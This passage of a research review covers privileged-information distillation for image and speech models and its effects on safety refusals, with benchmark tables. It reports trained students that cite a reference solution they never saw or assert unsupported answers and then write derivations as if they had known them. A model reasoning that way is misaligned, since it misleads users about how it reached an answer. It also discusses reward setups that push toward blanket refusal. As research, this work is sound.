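Averaging is especially harmful when the student could have found out what it was missing. A driver who can see through a parked lorry has no reason to slow down beside it, so a camera-only student that copies this driver doesn't learn to slow down. Similarly, a teacher that has read the caption has no need to ask the user what is in the bottle, so its student doesn't learn to ask.

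Robert and Qader conclude that extra information for the teacher helps only if the student, once in use, can reconstruct it. They connect this with work on language models that reason at length, in which teachers that had read the answer used fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe", and some students' accuracy fell by up to 17% in relative terms after training. But this criterion can't fully explain when extra information helps. In experiments by Ichihara and colleagues, solutions to unrelated maths problems often helped more than the correct solutions, and no student could have reconstructed those either. Robert and Qader describe their ranking of different kinds of information as only partly supported.

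### Students that cite what they have never seen

In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images, on difficult reasoning questions and gave a worked solution only to the teacher. After training, the student sometimes referred to a solution it had never received. In one answer, it wrote that "the reference solution says" no, noted that this contradicted its own calculation, and started to recheck its work. Such references became steadily more frequent over 100 training steps. Accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

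The divergence between teacher and student dropped briefly at the start and then levelled off near its initial value. When a separate teacher read the same input as the student, the divergence kept falling. The decomposition predicts this difference, because the mutual information is zero when both models have the same input.

It does not by itself predict the fall in accuracy. To explain the fall, Yang and colleagues split the update from each training example into two parts. One moves the student towards the average teacher, and the other moves it towards whatever is peculiar to that example's text. The second part averages to zero over many texts, but it doesn't shrink as the student improves. They argue that it eventually dominates and makes the student memorise which text belongs to which input.

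There are two reasons to doubt this. First, ordinary language-model training also has some loss that no model can remove, since text can't be predicted perfectly, and this doesn't normally make models worse. Second, the main runs used 256 questions per step from a set of about 123,000. If the runs that tracked these references used the same settings, few if any questions would have come up twice in 100 steps, so the model would have had little opportunity to memorise pairs.

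The references to an unseen solution may have a simpler cause. Every prompt to the teacher contains a reference solution, so the teacher is fairly likely to mention one, whatever the solution contains. The average teacher then mentions one too, as would a student that matched it perfectly. If so, the phrase belongs to the part of the loss that training can remove, and it could appear even if the text contained nothing hidden.

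Yang and colleagues also tried training on only the teacher's most likely token, which produced the most such references, and on only the student's most likely token, which produced the fewest. Both explanations fit that result, since the second method gives the student little chance to learn a phrase it wouldn't have used.

The proposal might produce a student that refers to a caption it has never seen, or warns about bleach in a bottle of water, but this is a prediction that none of these reasoning experiments tests. The risk probably depends on how developers present the text. If the teacher receives a transcript as though the user had typed it, there is no separate document to mention. If the prompt introduces it as "a transcript of the recording", the student may learn to write about transcripts even when the transcript is perfect.

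In *DAPD*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted a related failure in which a model asserts an unsupported answer and then writes a derivation as if it had known the answer all along. Averaged over Qwen3 models of five sizes, wrong claims of this kind rose from 13 to 37 per 10,000 answers during training, while accuracy on maths competitions fell from 59.6% to 53.2%. The extra wrong claims affect about one answer in 400, so they can directly explain only a small part of the drop in accuracy. They may be the most visible sign of a broader change in how the model reasons.

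*DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared giving hints to the teacher, to the student during training, or to both. When only one had the hints, the student did slightly better than with ordinary distillation at first but worse later, and its answers became less varied. When both had them, unequal information no longer caused the late decline, but the student still improved less than it did without hints. Giving both the same information is therefore not enough if the student comes to rely on text it won't have in use.

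### Changing how the student learns from the teacher

Several groups have proposed ways to keep the benefit of an informed teacher while limiting the harm. The gains reported below are in reasoning, coding and following instructions. The same methods might work for refusals, but these results don't establish that.

To test whether unequal information causes the wrong claims, Wu and colleagues also gave the student's copy of the model a complete solution during training. The student's copy read the answer it was predicting, while the teacher read the reference solution. This cut late wrong claims by 45% and left accuracy 6.2 points higher than ordinary self-distillation did. Their full method combines this comparison with others in which neither side has extra text. On Qwen3-4B, it raised the average score on six tests to 57.3, compared with 55.3 for ordinary self-distillation and 54.5 for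 the untrained model.

Another approach trains the teacher to be easier for the student to imitate. Feng and colleagues let the teacher read the student's complete attempt. If the attempt was correct, they trained the teacher to leave the student's probabilities unchanged. If it failed, they rewarded the teacher for reaching a correct answer while staying close to what the student would write. Qwen3-1.7B then averaged 48.4% on three maths competitions, compared with 42.8% after ordinary self-distillation. Reading the attempts and training the teacher each added less than one point on their own. The gain was also under one point in a single run with Qwen3-4B. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) similarly rewards the informed teacher for success and penalises it for moving away from the student.

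Yang and colleagues reward the student for correct final answers, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, instead of using the teacher as a target. The reward determines whether the tokens of an answer become more or less likely, and the teacher affects only how much each token's probability changes. Average accuracy on five sets of image questions was 56.2%, against 53.9% with the reward alone, 52.5% with ordinary self-distillation and 51.5% before training.

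Training the student with a reward would also change what it learns about the bottle. Suppose a judge who knows the contents penalises dangerous help ten times as heavily as a needless refusal. Refusing every time then gives the best average reward, so the student would move towards always refusing instead of settling at 23%. Developers would have to choose the penalties, and a student that refuses every question about an unlabelled bottle may annoy its users.

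Hossain and colleagues select the answers the student trains on. They cut off the student's attempts at various points and had the model continue them, with or without the reference solution. With the solution, Qwen3-1.7B correctly finished 77% of the attempts that had failed, compared with 37% without it. For attempts that had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. The teacher's advantage on failed attempts therefore depends heavily on text that the student won't have.

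They therefore train only on attempts that reach the correct answer. This beat ordinary self-distillation by 0.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.1 for Qwen3-8B, though it required generating many more attempts. But Robert and Qader cite an analysis with nearly the opposite conclusion, that distillation helps mainly on wrong attempts. The method would also be awkward to use for safety training, because it skips the harmful answers that most need correcting. If a model almost never declines harmful spoken requests, developers might have very few safe answers to train on.

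Yu and colleagues decide for each token how closely the student should imitate the teacher. They give the extra text to both the teacher and a copy of the student and compare their probabilities. If the two still disagree and the teacher is more confident, they take this as a sign of real ability and have the student imitate the teacher closely. If the two agree, the teacher's apparent advantage probably comes from the text, and the student imitates it less closely. With a larger Qwen3-VL model as teacher, a small one averaged 58.4 over eight tests, compared with 52.4 for ordinary distillation and 48.3 before training. The method can't work in the same way for self-distillation, because the teacher and the copy of the student start out identical and agree on every token.

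### Changing the text

The most direct remedy is to keep teacher-only information out of the text. *ViCuR* (2026) replaces the answer with a description of visible evidence, such as how the shapes in a diagram relate to each other. But if another model writes the description, the image doesn't fully determine it, because the model could have chosen different words or details, so the mutual information may shrink without disappearing.

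*VC-OPD* (2026) compares four kinds of extra text for the teacher while keeping the student the same: the reasoning, the answer, a general caption, and a description of the visual evidence relevant to the question. The question-specific description was the most useful for training. The teacher's score with each text did not determine how well its student did, as Xue and colleagues also found.

*Video-OPSD* (2026) gives the teacher visual information through video frames instead of text. The teacher sees only the frames that contain the evidence, while the student sees those frames mixed with others, so the teacher has less to search through. However, the teacher also receives the correct answer, so the method removes only part of the teacher-only information.

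*Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) applies the idea to safety. A frozen teacher reads a description of what the user probably intends, while the student has only the image and the request. The description is an interpretation and, according to the paper, may help only if it separates evidence from speculation and keeps any real uncertainty.

For the bottle, such a text would say that there is no label and that the contents are unknown. A careful teacher would then advise against drinking from any such bottle, and its answer would no longer depend on a fact missing from the photograph. The mutual information would fall to zero, so the student could learn the advice in full.

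## When the text leaves out what the student can perceive

The proposal's third premise is that the text keeps everything the safe decision depends on. This premise fails when the image or recording reveals a danger that the text omits. The unlabelled bottle was the opposite case, since its caption contained a fact that the photograph lacked.

### Two recordings with the same transcript

Suppose a user talking to a voice assistant about a packet of painkillers asks, "how many of these can I take?" The assistant should give the dose to a calm adult, but it should withhold the number from a distressed child and tell the child to fetch an adult, even though the transcript is the same in both cases.

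Let r(x) be the transcript of a recording x, and P(a | r(x)) the probability that the teacher gives answer a. Since r(adult) = r(child),

P(a | r(adult)) = P(a | r(child)) for every answer a.

A student that matches the teacher exactly on both recordings therefore treats them alike, however safe the teacher is and whichever KL divergence the training uses. If the teacher gives the dose with probability p, the student wrongly gives it to the child with probability p and wrongly withholds it from the adult with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to 100%, whereas a student that used the voice could reduce both to zero.

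Training can also make the student worse. Say the teacher gives the dose 90% of the time, whoever is asking, and the untrained student gives it to 90% of adults but only 30% of children. The forward KL is zero for the adult and 0.79 nats for the child, and training can bring the child's figure to zero only by raising the student's rate for children from 30% to 90%. If we treat the answer as a single choice, on-policy distillation scores the student about −1.9 for withholding the dose from the child and +1.1 for giving it.

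In this case the loss can fall to zero, so developers can't detect the problem from the training curve. In the bottle example, part of the loss stayed above zero however long the training ran.

The argument applies only when the right answers to the two recordings differ. If the teacher asked who was going to take the tablets, that would be a good response for the student to learn for both. The training set also has to include children's voices for the loss to act on them directly, and the student has to distinguish between the recordings already for training to remove that distinction.

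The same thing can happen with a picture. A camper photographs a charcoal grill burning inside a closed tent and asks how to keep it going overnight. The carbon monoxide could kill the camper, but the caption, "a small charcoal grill with glowing coals", leaves out the tent. The teacher, which reads only the caption, treats the question as a harmless one about a grill outdoors and explains how to feed the coals. Training then pushes the student towards the same advice, even though the student can see the tent.

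### Dangers that only the sound reveals

In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight speech models in English and Chinese on requests that only the recording showed to be dangerous, such as a child's voice asking how to use a power drill or slurred speech asking how to start a car. A text model and then a human reviewer checked that each transcript was harmless on its own. The models received a general reminder that voices and background sounds might matter. An answer counted as safety-aware only if it mentioned the cue in the recording and either warned the user or declined.

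The table gives results, in percent, for Gemini 3 Pro and the thinking variant of Qwen3-Omni. "Asked" is how often the model identified the cue when asked directly, for example whether the speaker was a child or an adult. "Heard" is how often it gave a safety-aware answer to the recording, and "written" is how often it did so when the cue was stated in words.

| Cue | Gemini, asked | Gemini, heard | Gemini, written | Qwen, asked | Qwen, heard | Qwen, written |
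|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 83.1 | 39.5 | 85.0 | 92.0 | 18.5 | 58.0 |
| Angry voice | 64.3 | 16.3 | 32.0 | 48.0 | 1.3 | 22.0 |
| Slurred speech | 92.5 | 76.1 | 92.0 | 81.6 | 25.9 | 62.5 |
| Child in the background | 84.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 96.0 | 49.3 | 68.0 |

Both models usually recognised a child's voice when asked, but they often ignored it when answering an ordinary request. Distillation from a teacher that reads bare transcripts could remove the caution a model already shows when it hears a child, and models differ in how much they show. The standard Qwen3-Omni acted on a child's voice in 0.5% of cases and GPT-4o-Audio in none, so there is almost no caution to remove. Gemini 3 Flash acted on it in 49.3% of cases, so it could lose far more.

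Most of the speech was synthetic. When three adults re-recorded the scripts for several tests, average scores changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, but the re-recordings didn't include children's voices or slurred speech. Wang, Liu and colleagues also chose prominent cues, so models may do worse with subtler ones.

Training that focuses on words may already have taught models to discard information about the speaker's voice. In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 70 questions that are safe to answer for an adult but risky for a child, including one about how many sleeping pills to take. They recorded each question in a synthetic child's voice and a synthetic adult's voice, then compared the resulting hidden states in Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio.

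When the speaker stated an age, such as six or thirty, the hidden states for children and adults moved apart between layers 7 and 14, where the models appear to work out what a request means. When only the voice differed, the hidden states became more alike across the same layers. In a separate test, simple classifiers could identify age, gender and emotion from the first seven layers, but their accuracy fell to nearly chance after that. Yang, Wang and colleagues attribute this to training that favours what is said over who is speaking. If they are right, distillation from bare transcripts would strengthen that bias.

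Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, built a safety filter that avoids the problem by judging the waveform and the transcript separately. One part scores the sound for cues such as a child's voice, a celebrity's voice or gunfire. The other transcribes the speech and scores the words for risks such as fraud or sexual content. A rule applies only if all the scores it uses reach their thresholds:

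s_k ≥ τ_k for every sound cue k in the rule, and c_l ≥ τ_l for every content risk l in the rule.

A rule can thus block sexual content spoken in a child's voice, while other rules cover sexual content and children's voices separately. AudioGuard correctly labelled both the sound and the content of 83.2% of spoken clips with such combinations, compared with 35.7% for Gemini 3 and 28.9% for GPT-Audio. On an existing test without audio-specific risks, its lead over Gemini 3 was smaller, at 91.3% to 90.0%.

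These results show that some dangers are present only in the sound, but not how common such dangers are, because Kang and colleagues kept unsafe clips only if ordinary transcript filters had failed to flag them. Some of their figures also conflict. On one set of clips, AudioGuard's accuracy is 89.0% for both labels together but 79.0% for the sound label alone, which is impossible if an answer must get both labels right to count as correct in the joint score.

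### When ignoring the voice is right

A teacher that can't hear the speaker has an advantage when the voice shouldn't affect the answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues also played models two identical job histories in different voices and asked which speaker was more suitable. In English comparisons of competence, Gemini 3 Pro avoided an unjustified preference only 4.0% of the time, compared with 53.2% when a spoken description stated the demographic difference.

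The wording of the question caused some of this bias. Offering a neutral option raised the average rate of fair answers across models from 2.8% to 14.3%. A teacher that reads two identical transcripts can't prefer one voice over the other, so training the student to match it would push the student towards fairness.

Developers have to decide which cues should change an answer. *ParaS2S* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, gives its highest score to a model that guides a minor away from buying alcohol, but also to one that suggests different swimwear depending on the user's gender. A student that learns to adjust its answers to the speaker's voice in general may also do so when giving hiring advice.

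### Dangers that only the picture reveals

The evidence for pictures is thinner. *Safety for Whom?* comes close to the camper's situation, since it pairs 2,902 harmful requests with short first-person video clips like those smart glasses would record. Gemma 4 E4B gave unsafe answers to 62.9% of requests that endangered the wearer and 50.7% of those that endangered someone visible in the clip. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, replying in speech, gave unsafe answers to 50.1% and 42.2% for the same two groups.

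However, the requests are harmful in themselves, so a teacher reading only the words could recognise many of the dangers. People wrote 393 of the requests while watching the clips, and language models wrote the rest from written descriptions. The models could hardly have based requests on details that the descriptions omitted, so the benchmark probably contains few of the dangers that captions miss.

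MSSBench is a more direct test because it scores models on both declining unsafe requests and answering safe ones. *SafeCap* reports MSSBench results for four versions of Qwen3.5, a model that reads images. For each version, the score was 3 to 10 points lower when a text-only model answered from the Qwen model's caption than when the Qwen model answered from the image. Because different models gave the answers, details missing from the captions may not explain the whole difference. Scores from the images were only about 50%, which a model would get by answering every request if half of them were unsafe. In VLSBench, another test in the same comparison, the harm also appears in the image.

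### Adding tags to the transcript

One remedy is to write the missing cues into the text, for instance by adding "the speaker is a distressed child" to the transcript. The two painkiller recordings then have different text, so the teacher can answer them differently. *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (2025) belongs to a line of work that aligns speech models with written descriptions of speech.

The written-cue results suggest that the teacher would often give a safety-aware answer if the text stated the cue. Stating that the speaker was a child raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate of safety-aware answers from 39.5% to 85.0%. Written cues helped much less with anger, where Gemini reached only 32.0%. The best of three text-only models reached 88.8%, so a separate teacher might work better for that cue than a copy of the student.

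In *ParaBridge*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested tagged transcripts in distillation. They trained the thinking variant of Qwen3-Omni on 1,000 recordings with a child speaking or audible in the background. One teacher read the exact transcript and a correct description of the cue, while the other heard the recording. Both teachers were copies of the student, but only the teachers received a reminder to attend to voices or background sounds. The table shows the student's results without the reminder.

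| Teacher | Average on six sound-safety tasks | Empathy in conversation (1–5) | Speech understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.6% | 3.27 | 71.8% |
| Reads transcript and tag | 29.2% | 3.54 | 65.1% |
| Hears the recording | 40.3% | 3.92 | 72.5% |

The tagged transcripts doubled the safety score but lowered speech understanding by almost seven points. The student did no better than the 29.0% that the untrained model scores with the reminder. The tags were also perfect, because Wang, Ni and colleagues took them from the labels they had used to make the recordings. An automatic tagger would make mistakes. Each result comes from a single training run. The comparison did not include a teacher that read the bare transcript, which would have tested the equal-treatment argument directly.

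### Captions trained to mention danger

*SafeCap* tries to improve the text for pictures. The model writes a caption and then an answer, and reinforcement learning rewards both. A judge scores the answer's usefulness from 0 to 5, and the reward multiplies this by 0.35 for each point of risk. The caption's reward is

R_caption = g · u.

Here u is a score from 0 to 5 for how much the caption describes, and g is 1 if the agreement check described earlier passes and 0 if it fails. In the tent example, a caption that left out the tent would earn nothing if the model warned about fumes and the text-only model didn't.

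Training raised the average safety score of Qwen3.5-4B-Base from 40.4 to 59.4 when the model wrote a caption and then answered with the image still available. But when a text-only model answered from the captions alone, as a text-reading teacher would, training lowered the safety score from 42.8 to 39.6. For the other three models, the trained captions improved the text-only model's average over safety and vision tests combined. On MSSBench, training made little difference, and all four models still scored between 49% and 52% when they wrote a caption first.

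Better captions also seem to explain only part of the safety gain. Removing the caption reward lowered the score by 2.5 points when the model captioned first, while removing the answer reward lowered it by 6.5. In one published example, training changed the model's decision more than its caption. A user asked how to buy a pistol from a website, both shown in an image, and the untrained model listed the steps even though its caption already mentioned the pistol and an apparent marketplace for illicit goods.

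### A teacher that uses the raw input

The *ParaBridge* teacher that hears the recording can react to any cue the model can perceive, including cues nobody has tagged. Its student was trained on children's voices and background sounds but also improved on emotional speech, from 0% to 55.6%. When Wang, Ni and colleagues removed the cue and kept the words, the student gave a needless warning or refusal in 3.4% of cases, compared with 6.1% for the untrained model with the reminder, so it had not simply become more cautious.

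The gains were uneven. The share of safety-aware answers to a child's voice rose only from 6.1% to 18.4%, and in MiMo-Audio, where the reminder made less difference, from 1.8% to 3.1%. This kind of teacher brings out caution that a model already has, but it can't supply judgement that only the text-reading copy shows.

Developers might therefore want both teachers, as in H-OPD. With forward KL, the best student is again the weighted average of its teachers. Suppose the text-reading teacher gives the child the dose 90% of the time and the hearing teacher does so 10% of the time. With equal weights, the student gives it 50% of the time. Even with three-quarters of the weight on the hearing teacher, the student gives it 30% of the time, which is no better than before training. Using only the hearing teacher whenever a dangerous cue is present would work better than averaging, but it requires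 a way to detect the cue, such as the sound-scoring part of AudioGuard.

A judge with access to the raw input can still be unreliable. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 52.1% of the time when it judged single replies without a stated cue, but 80.6% of the time when it compared two replies. A judge that hears the audio may therefore be more useful for ranking answers than for approving them one by one.

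A signal based on images can fail in ways that are harder to notice. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, examined a safety score that compares images from a simulated racing car with captions describing safe and dangerous driving. They conclude that the score mainly measured how closely the view resembled the racetrack scene that the captions had in common. About 20 steps before the car hit something, the score fell, as a hazard detector's would, but the drop was clear when obstacles were far away and indistinguishable from zero when they were near. Negating the "safe" captions hardly changed it.

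### Whether a longer caption is enough

The third premise holds if any two inputs with the same text call for the same answer. Longer captions reduce the problem, because each relevant detail separates inputs that would otherwise share a caption. But they can't be relied on to remove it, because a picture contains far more details than anyone would write down, and which ones matter depends on the question. For example, the tent is irrelevant if the camper asks what brand the grill is.

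The writer therefore has to know the question and recognise what could make it dangerous, which is much of the safety judgement the teacher was supposed to supply. If the writer follows fixed instructions, whoever wrote those instructions has already chosen what to describe. The *SafeCap* scoring guide lists subjects, attributes, actions, layout, setting and visible text, and a caption can cover all six without mentioning that the tent is closed. AudioGuard likewise reacts only to the sounds on its list.

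Moving the judgement to the writer can still be worthwhile. The student doesn't need the writer after training, so developers can use a large model or a human expert that would be too slow or expensive to consult on every request. But a writer that can see more detail than the student may mention things the student can't make out, and longer captions are likely to contain more of them. Adding detail to fix an omission can therefore create the problem of the unlabelled bottle.

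Before training, developers can test a caption writer on pairs of photographs that differ in one dangerous detail, such as a grill in a closed tent and the same grill on open ground. They would count how often the two captions lead the teacher to different answers, and how often the student can tell the photographs apart.

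## Training methods that pair a text teacher with an image or audio student

Several groups have trained models on recordings or images to match a teacher that reads the same content as text. Most wanted better answers to spoken or pictured questions, not more refusals, so most of their scores measure knowledge and reasoning. Only Xu and colleagues designed their method for safety.

Depending on the method, the student learns to match the teacher's finished answers, its probabilities for each token, or its hidden states. These methods need the text mainly during training. Other systems convert every input to text before a model answers it, which requires no training but has its own drawbacks.

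### Matching finished answers

Wang and colleagues, who compared refusals in six speech models, also trained one of them, Qwen2.5-Omni. The teacher was its text backbone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They took questions from Open-Orca, a public set of instructions, and used a speech synthesiser to make 44,753 spoken training examples. Another 22,456 examples stayed as text. The loss for a spoken question is

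L = CE + λτ² · KL,

where CE is the hard-target loss on a written answer, and KL is the divergence between the teacher's probabilities for the typed question and the student's for the spoken one. The temperature τ, set to 2, softens both sets of probabilities, and λ is 0.5. The written answer came either from the dataset or from the teacher.

| Training | VoiceBench overall | Spoken AdvBench requests refused (%) |
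|---|---|---|
| None | 75.08 | 99.80 |
| Dataset's answers | 71.25 | 98.65 |
| Dataset's answers and KL | 74.40 | 99.80 |
| Teacher's answers | 75.66 | 99.23 |
| Teacher's answers and KL | 75.76 | 99.42 |
| Teacher's answers, spoken and typed questions | 77.19 | 99.23 |

Training on the dataset's answers made the model worse, while training on the teacher's answers made it slightly better. Adding the KL term when training on the teacher's answers changed little. The largest gain came from training on typed questions as well as spoken ones.

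The refusal scores provide almost no evidence about whether distillation improves safety, because the student had almost no room to improve. Before training, Qwen2.5-Omni declined all but one of AdvBench's 520 requests. The drop to 99.23% means that it failed to decline three more. The teacher had declined only 98.85% of the typed requests, so a perfect copy of it would have refused slightly less often than the untrained student. LLaMA-Omni, which declined 11.35% of the spoken requests, would have been a far more informative student.

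Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, used a similar method for images of text, with each model as its own teacher. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.56% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K when they were typed, but only 30.71% when the same words were shown as an image. The model could usually read the words, but its answers averaged 618 characters for typed questions and 32 for images, so it was mostly skipping the working. Sun and colleagues also sorted 4,195 errors made by seven models, and found that calculation errors made up a larger share with images, while the shares of faulty reasoning and missing knowledge hardly changed.

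To narrow the gap between accuracy on text and on images, one method has a model solve typed problems and keeps the solutions that reach the right answer. It then pairs each solution with an image of its problem and trains the language model to write that solution, leaving the image encoder unchanged. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose to 92.72% on images and rose slightly to 94.09% on text. In InternVL3-8B, the gap between text and images shrank from 35.48 points to 0.16.

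The student practises on solutions that the model wrote after reading the typed problems. Sun and colleagues call the method on-policy because the model wrote these solutions itself, but the student would rarely have begun them from the image. In that respect the method is closer to off-policy distillation.

Keeping the wrong solutions lowered accuracy on images by only 1.29 points. But a model that solves 94% of problems writes few wrong solutions, so the test doesn't show what happens with a teacher that often gives harmful answers.

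These results are encouraging for images of harmful text, because the model already had the ability it needed but failed to use it. If it gives harmful answers to such images for the same reason, a text-reading teacher could correct that too. Real images may be harder than the training images, so a student trained only on clean print may still fail on handwritten text. Before training, changing the font alone shifted accuracy by up to 47 points, and handwriting caused the largest losses.

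### Matching probabilities on the student's own answers

Cao and colleagues used on-policy distillation in X-OPD, with the speech model Qwen3-Omni-A3B-Instruct as the student and its text-only counterpart as the teacher. They removed recordings with more than 5% of the words wrong, which left 27,847 pairs of typed and spoken prompts, with about 232 hours of synthetic speech.

The student answers both the typed prompt T and the spoken prompt S, and the teacher reads T in both cases. Tokens in answers to typed prompts get an in-modal advantage, and tokens in answers to spoken prompts get a cross-modal advantage, which is the score already given for speech:

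A_in = ln p_teacher(y_t | T, y_<t) − ln p_student(y_t | T, y_<t)

A_cross = ln p_teacher(y_t | T, y_<t) − ln p_student(y_t | S, y_<t)

The two kinds of answer have weights λ and 1 − λ, and the main version sets λ to 0.5. Training updates only the language model and keeps the audio encoder and adapter fixed.

They measured the percentage by which the student's scores fell below the text-only model's, averaged over three benchmarks. The last column of the table gives accuracy on MMAR, a test of reasoning about sound, music and speech.

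| Training | Shortfall on speech (%) | Shortfall on text (%) | MMAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.29 | 5.51 | 71.3 |
| Dataset's answers | 22.76 | 17.49 | 60.3 |
| Teacher's answers | 19.62 | 15.02 | 59.9 |
| GKD with forward KL | 20.23 | 15.81 | 60.0 |
| X-OPD, typed prompts only | 6.91 | 2.43 | 70.7 |
| X-OPD, spoken prompts only | 5.08 | 2.52 | 69.8 |
| X-OPD, both | 3.43 | 0.97 | 69.3 |

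X-OPD cut the shortfall on speech from 11.29% to 3.43%, whereas the three baselines, including the distillation method GKD, nearly doubled it. The baselines also made the model much worse on text, so difficulty in transferring skills from text to speech can't explain all of the damage. They ran in different training software from X-OPD, and GKD also used a different divergence, among other things, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of having the student write the answers. Wang and colleagues also got a small improvement by training an older, weaker student on the teacher's answers.

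Training on typed prompts alone produced more than half of X-OPD's improvement on speech, reducing the shortfall to 6.91%. The student had also fallen behind its teacher on text, and catching up there helped it with speech. A model that already refuses typed requests as reliably as its teacher would gain less from training on typed prompts.

Replacing the teacher with the larger Qwen3-A22B-Instruct, which scores higher on all three benchmarks, did not help and left a shortfall of 5.55% on speech. Cao and colleagues suggest that a student learns more easily from a teacher of similar ability. They give no separate score for AdvBench, the safety test among the seven parts of *VoiceBench*. The student's average on *VoiceBench* barely changed, from 89.22 to 89.29.

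*CORD* (2026) dispenses with the separate teacher. The model hears a question and writes an answer, and the same model, reading the question as text, supplies the target for each token. The loss uses the reverse KL divergence

D_t = KL( p(· | recording, y_<t) ‖ p(· | text, y_<t) ),

and multiplies it by two weights. One is 2 for the 20 tokens with the largest divergence in an answer and 1 for the rest. The other falls steadily from 2 at the first token to 1 at the last. A token with a large divergence at the start of an answer therefore counts four times as much as an ordinary one at the end.

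Giving early tokens more weight might suit refusals even better than the maths problems in the training set. In tests by Fu and colleagues, the divergence between a model with a safety instruction and one without it peaked within the first ten tokens, whereas in *CORD* the correlation between a token's position and its divergence was only −0.14.

The method also samples four answers to each recording and rewards those that a judge model rates as consistent with the text-reading copy's answer. Because this reward depends only on agreement, a harmful answer would earn it in safety training whenever the text-reading copy gave the same answer. The reward was unstable when used without distillation, with accuracy on spoken maths problems rising from 20.73% to 35.59% after 500 steps but falling to 19.89% after 1,000.

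In *CORD*, training on 80,000 maths problems in synthetic speech reduced the average gap between text and speech by 41.6% in Qwen2-Audio and 44.8% in Step-Audio2-mini. Forward KL reduced it by 28.5% and 10.5%, respectively. The gap also narrowed on general-knowledge and science questions, which is modest evidence that this kind of training can carry over to subjects outside the training set. *CORD* doesn't report refusals.

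Two speech models from October 2026 use a text teacher as one step in a longer training process. *CONVEXLLM* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns each short stretch of sound into a weighted average of 16 of the language model's own token vectors, so that speech enters the model close to where text does. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original language model, reads the transcript. The student learns to minimise the forward KL divergence between the teacher's predictions and its own at each token of an answer from the training data. The trained student refused 99.62% of spoken AdvBench requests. Distillation may have contributed little to this score, because six of the ten models in the comparison also refused more than 98%, and Hsu and colleagues did not train a version of the full model without the teacher.

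In *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026), the speech-technology company iFlytek describes using on-policy distillation. As in X-OPD, the student answers both spoken and typed prompts, and a text-only teacher reads the transcript. To save computation, iFlytek calculates the loss over only the 64 tokens to which the teacher assigns the highest probability at each position, after rescaling both models' probabilities to add up to 1 over those tokens.

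This shortcut could be a problem for refusals. If the student gives a 90% probability to a harmful continuation that is not among the teacher's 64 tokens, the loss can still be zero, because it compares only how the two models divide probability among those 64. The student would then usually write the harmful continuation. A common opening such as "Sure" would probably be among the 64, but an unusual one might not be. The model scored 90.35 on *VoiceBench*, with no separate figure for refusals.

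### Matching hidden states

Xu and colleagues trained a model to produce similar hidden states for a picture and its caption, reasoning that the layers that trigger refusals for text should then also trigger them for pictures. They call the method text-guided alignment and apply it while a language model is first learning to use images.

A vision model writes a caption for each training image, and a search program finds a similar text in a collection of about 1.16 million. The student receives this retrieved text together with the image and an instruction. At each layer j, let I_j, C_j and R_j be the average hidden states for the image, the caption and the retrieved text. The alignment loss at that layer is

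−cos(I_j, C_j) + ln( 1 + exp( cos(R_j, C_j) − cos(I_j, C_j) ) ),

where cos is the cosine similarity. The first term pulls the image towards its caption. The second adds a penalty that grows when the image is less similar to the caption than the retrieved text is. Training adds up these losses over all layers and includes the usual loss for predicting the answer. The caption's hidden states act as the teacher, and the loss doesn't change them directly.

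Xu and colleagues used Mistral-7B as the language model and trained on the roughly 1.2 million images used for an earlier model, LLaVA-1.5. Few of these images were toxic. For the test, they asked models to describe the toxic content of an image and counted how often the response was not toxic. The table compares this rate with the same language model's score on captions of the images.

| Content | Mistral-7B, captions (%) | LLaVA-1.6, images (%) | Text-guided alignment, images (%) |
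|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 27.45 | 1.05 | 20.65 |
| Blood | 12.31 | 0.56 | 9.48 |
| Insulting gestures | 43.18 | 0.78 | 22.73 |
| Alcohol | 32.52 | 0.25 | 17.92 |
| Cigarettes | 22.57 | 0.17 | 17.29 |
| Guns | 52.46 | 1.95 | 30.83 |
| Knives | 45.91 | 1.22 | 29.42 |

This is a large improvement over LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same language model but different training images. The new model avoided toxic responses to images 53% to 77% as often as Mistral-7B avoided them for captions. It still gave toxic responses to most images in every category, partly because Mistral-7B's own refusals were weak. A language model that refuses more typed requests might pass on more safety behaviour, but that would need testing.

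The best results also seem to depend on giving the model retrieved text when it is used, and 5,000 of the texts in the collection were deliberately toxic. Without retrieved text, the method still did better than LLaVA-1.5, so the training had some effect. The test is also narrower than a test of whether a model declines to give dangerous help, since a model can safely describe a photograph of a knife. Counting every description of alcohol as toxic would reward over-refusal.

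### Adding a vision teacher

*H-OPD* uses two teachers. A vision model reads the image, and a text-only model reads the question with a description of the image that the vision model wrote in advance. The student writes an answer from the image, and both teachers give their probabilities for each next token. The method measures each teacher's uncertainty by its entropy, H, which is zero when the teacher gives one token all the probability. The vision teacher's weight is

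w = exp(−H_vision/τ) / [ exp(−H_vision/τ) + exp(−H_text/τ) ],

and the text teacher's is 1 − w, so the more confident teacher counts for more. The parameter τ controls how strongly confidence matters. The student minimises its reverse KL divergence from the weighted average of the two teachers, over a short list of the tokens they consider most likely.

In *H-OPD*, Qwen3-VL-2B averaged 48.1 across 11 tests of reasoning and visual understanding before training, 51.1 after learning from a vision teacher alone and 53.5 after learning from both a vision teacher and a text teacher. For Qwen3-VL-4B, with larger teachers, the averages were 59.1, 60.9 and 61.7. The text teacher seems to help, but part of the gain may come from having any second teacher. The paper reports no safety scores.

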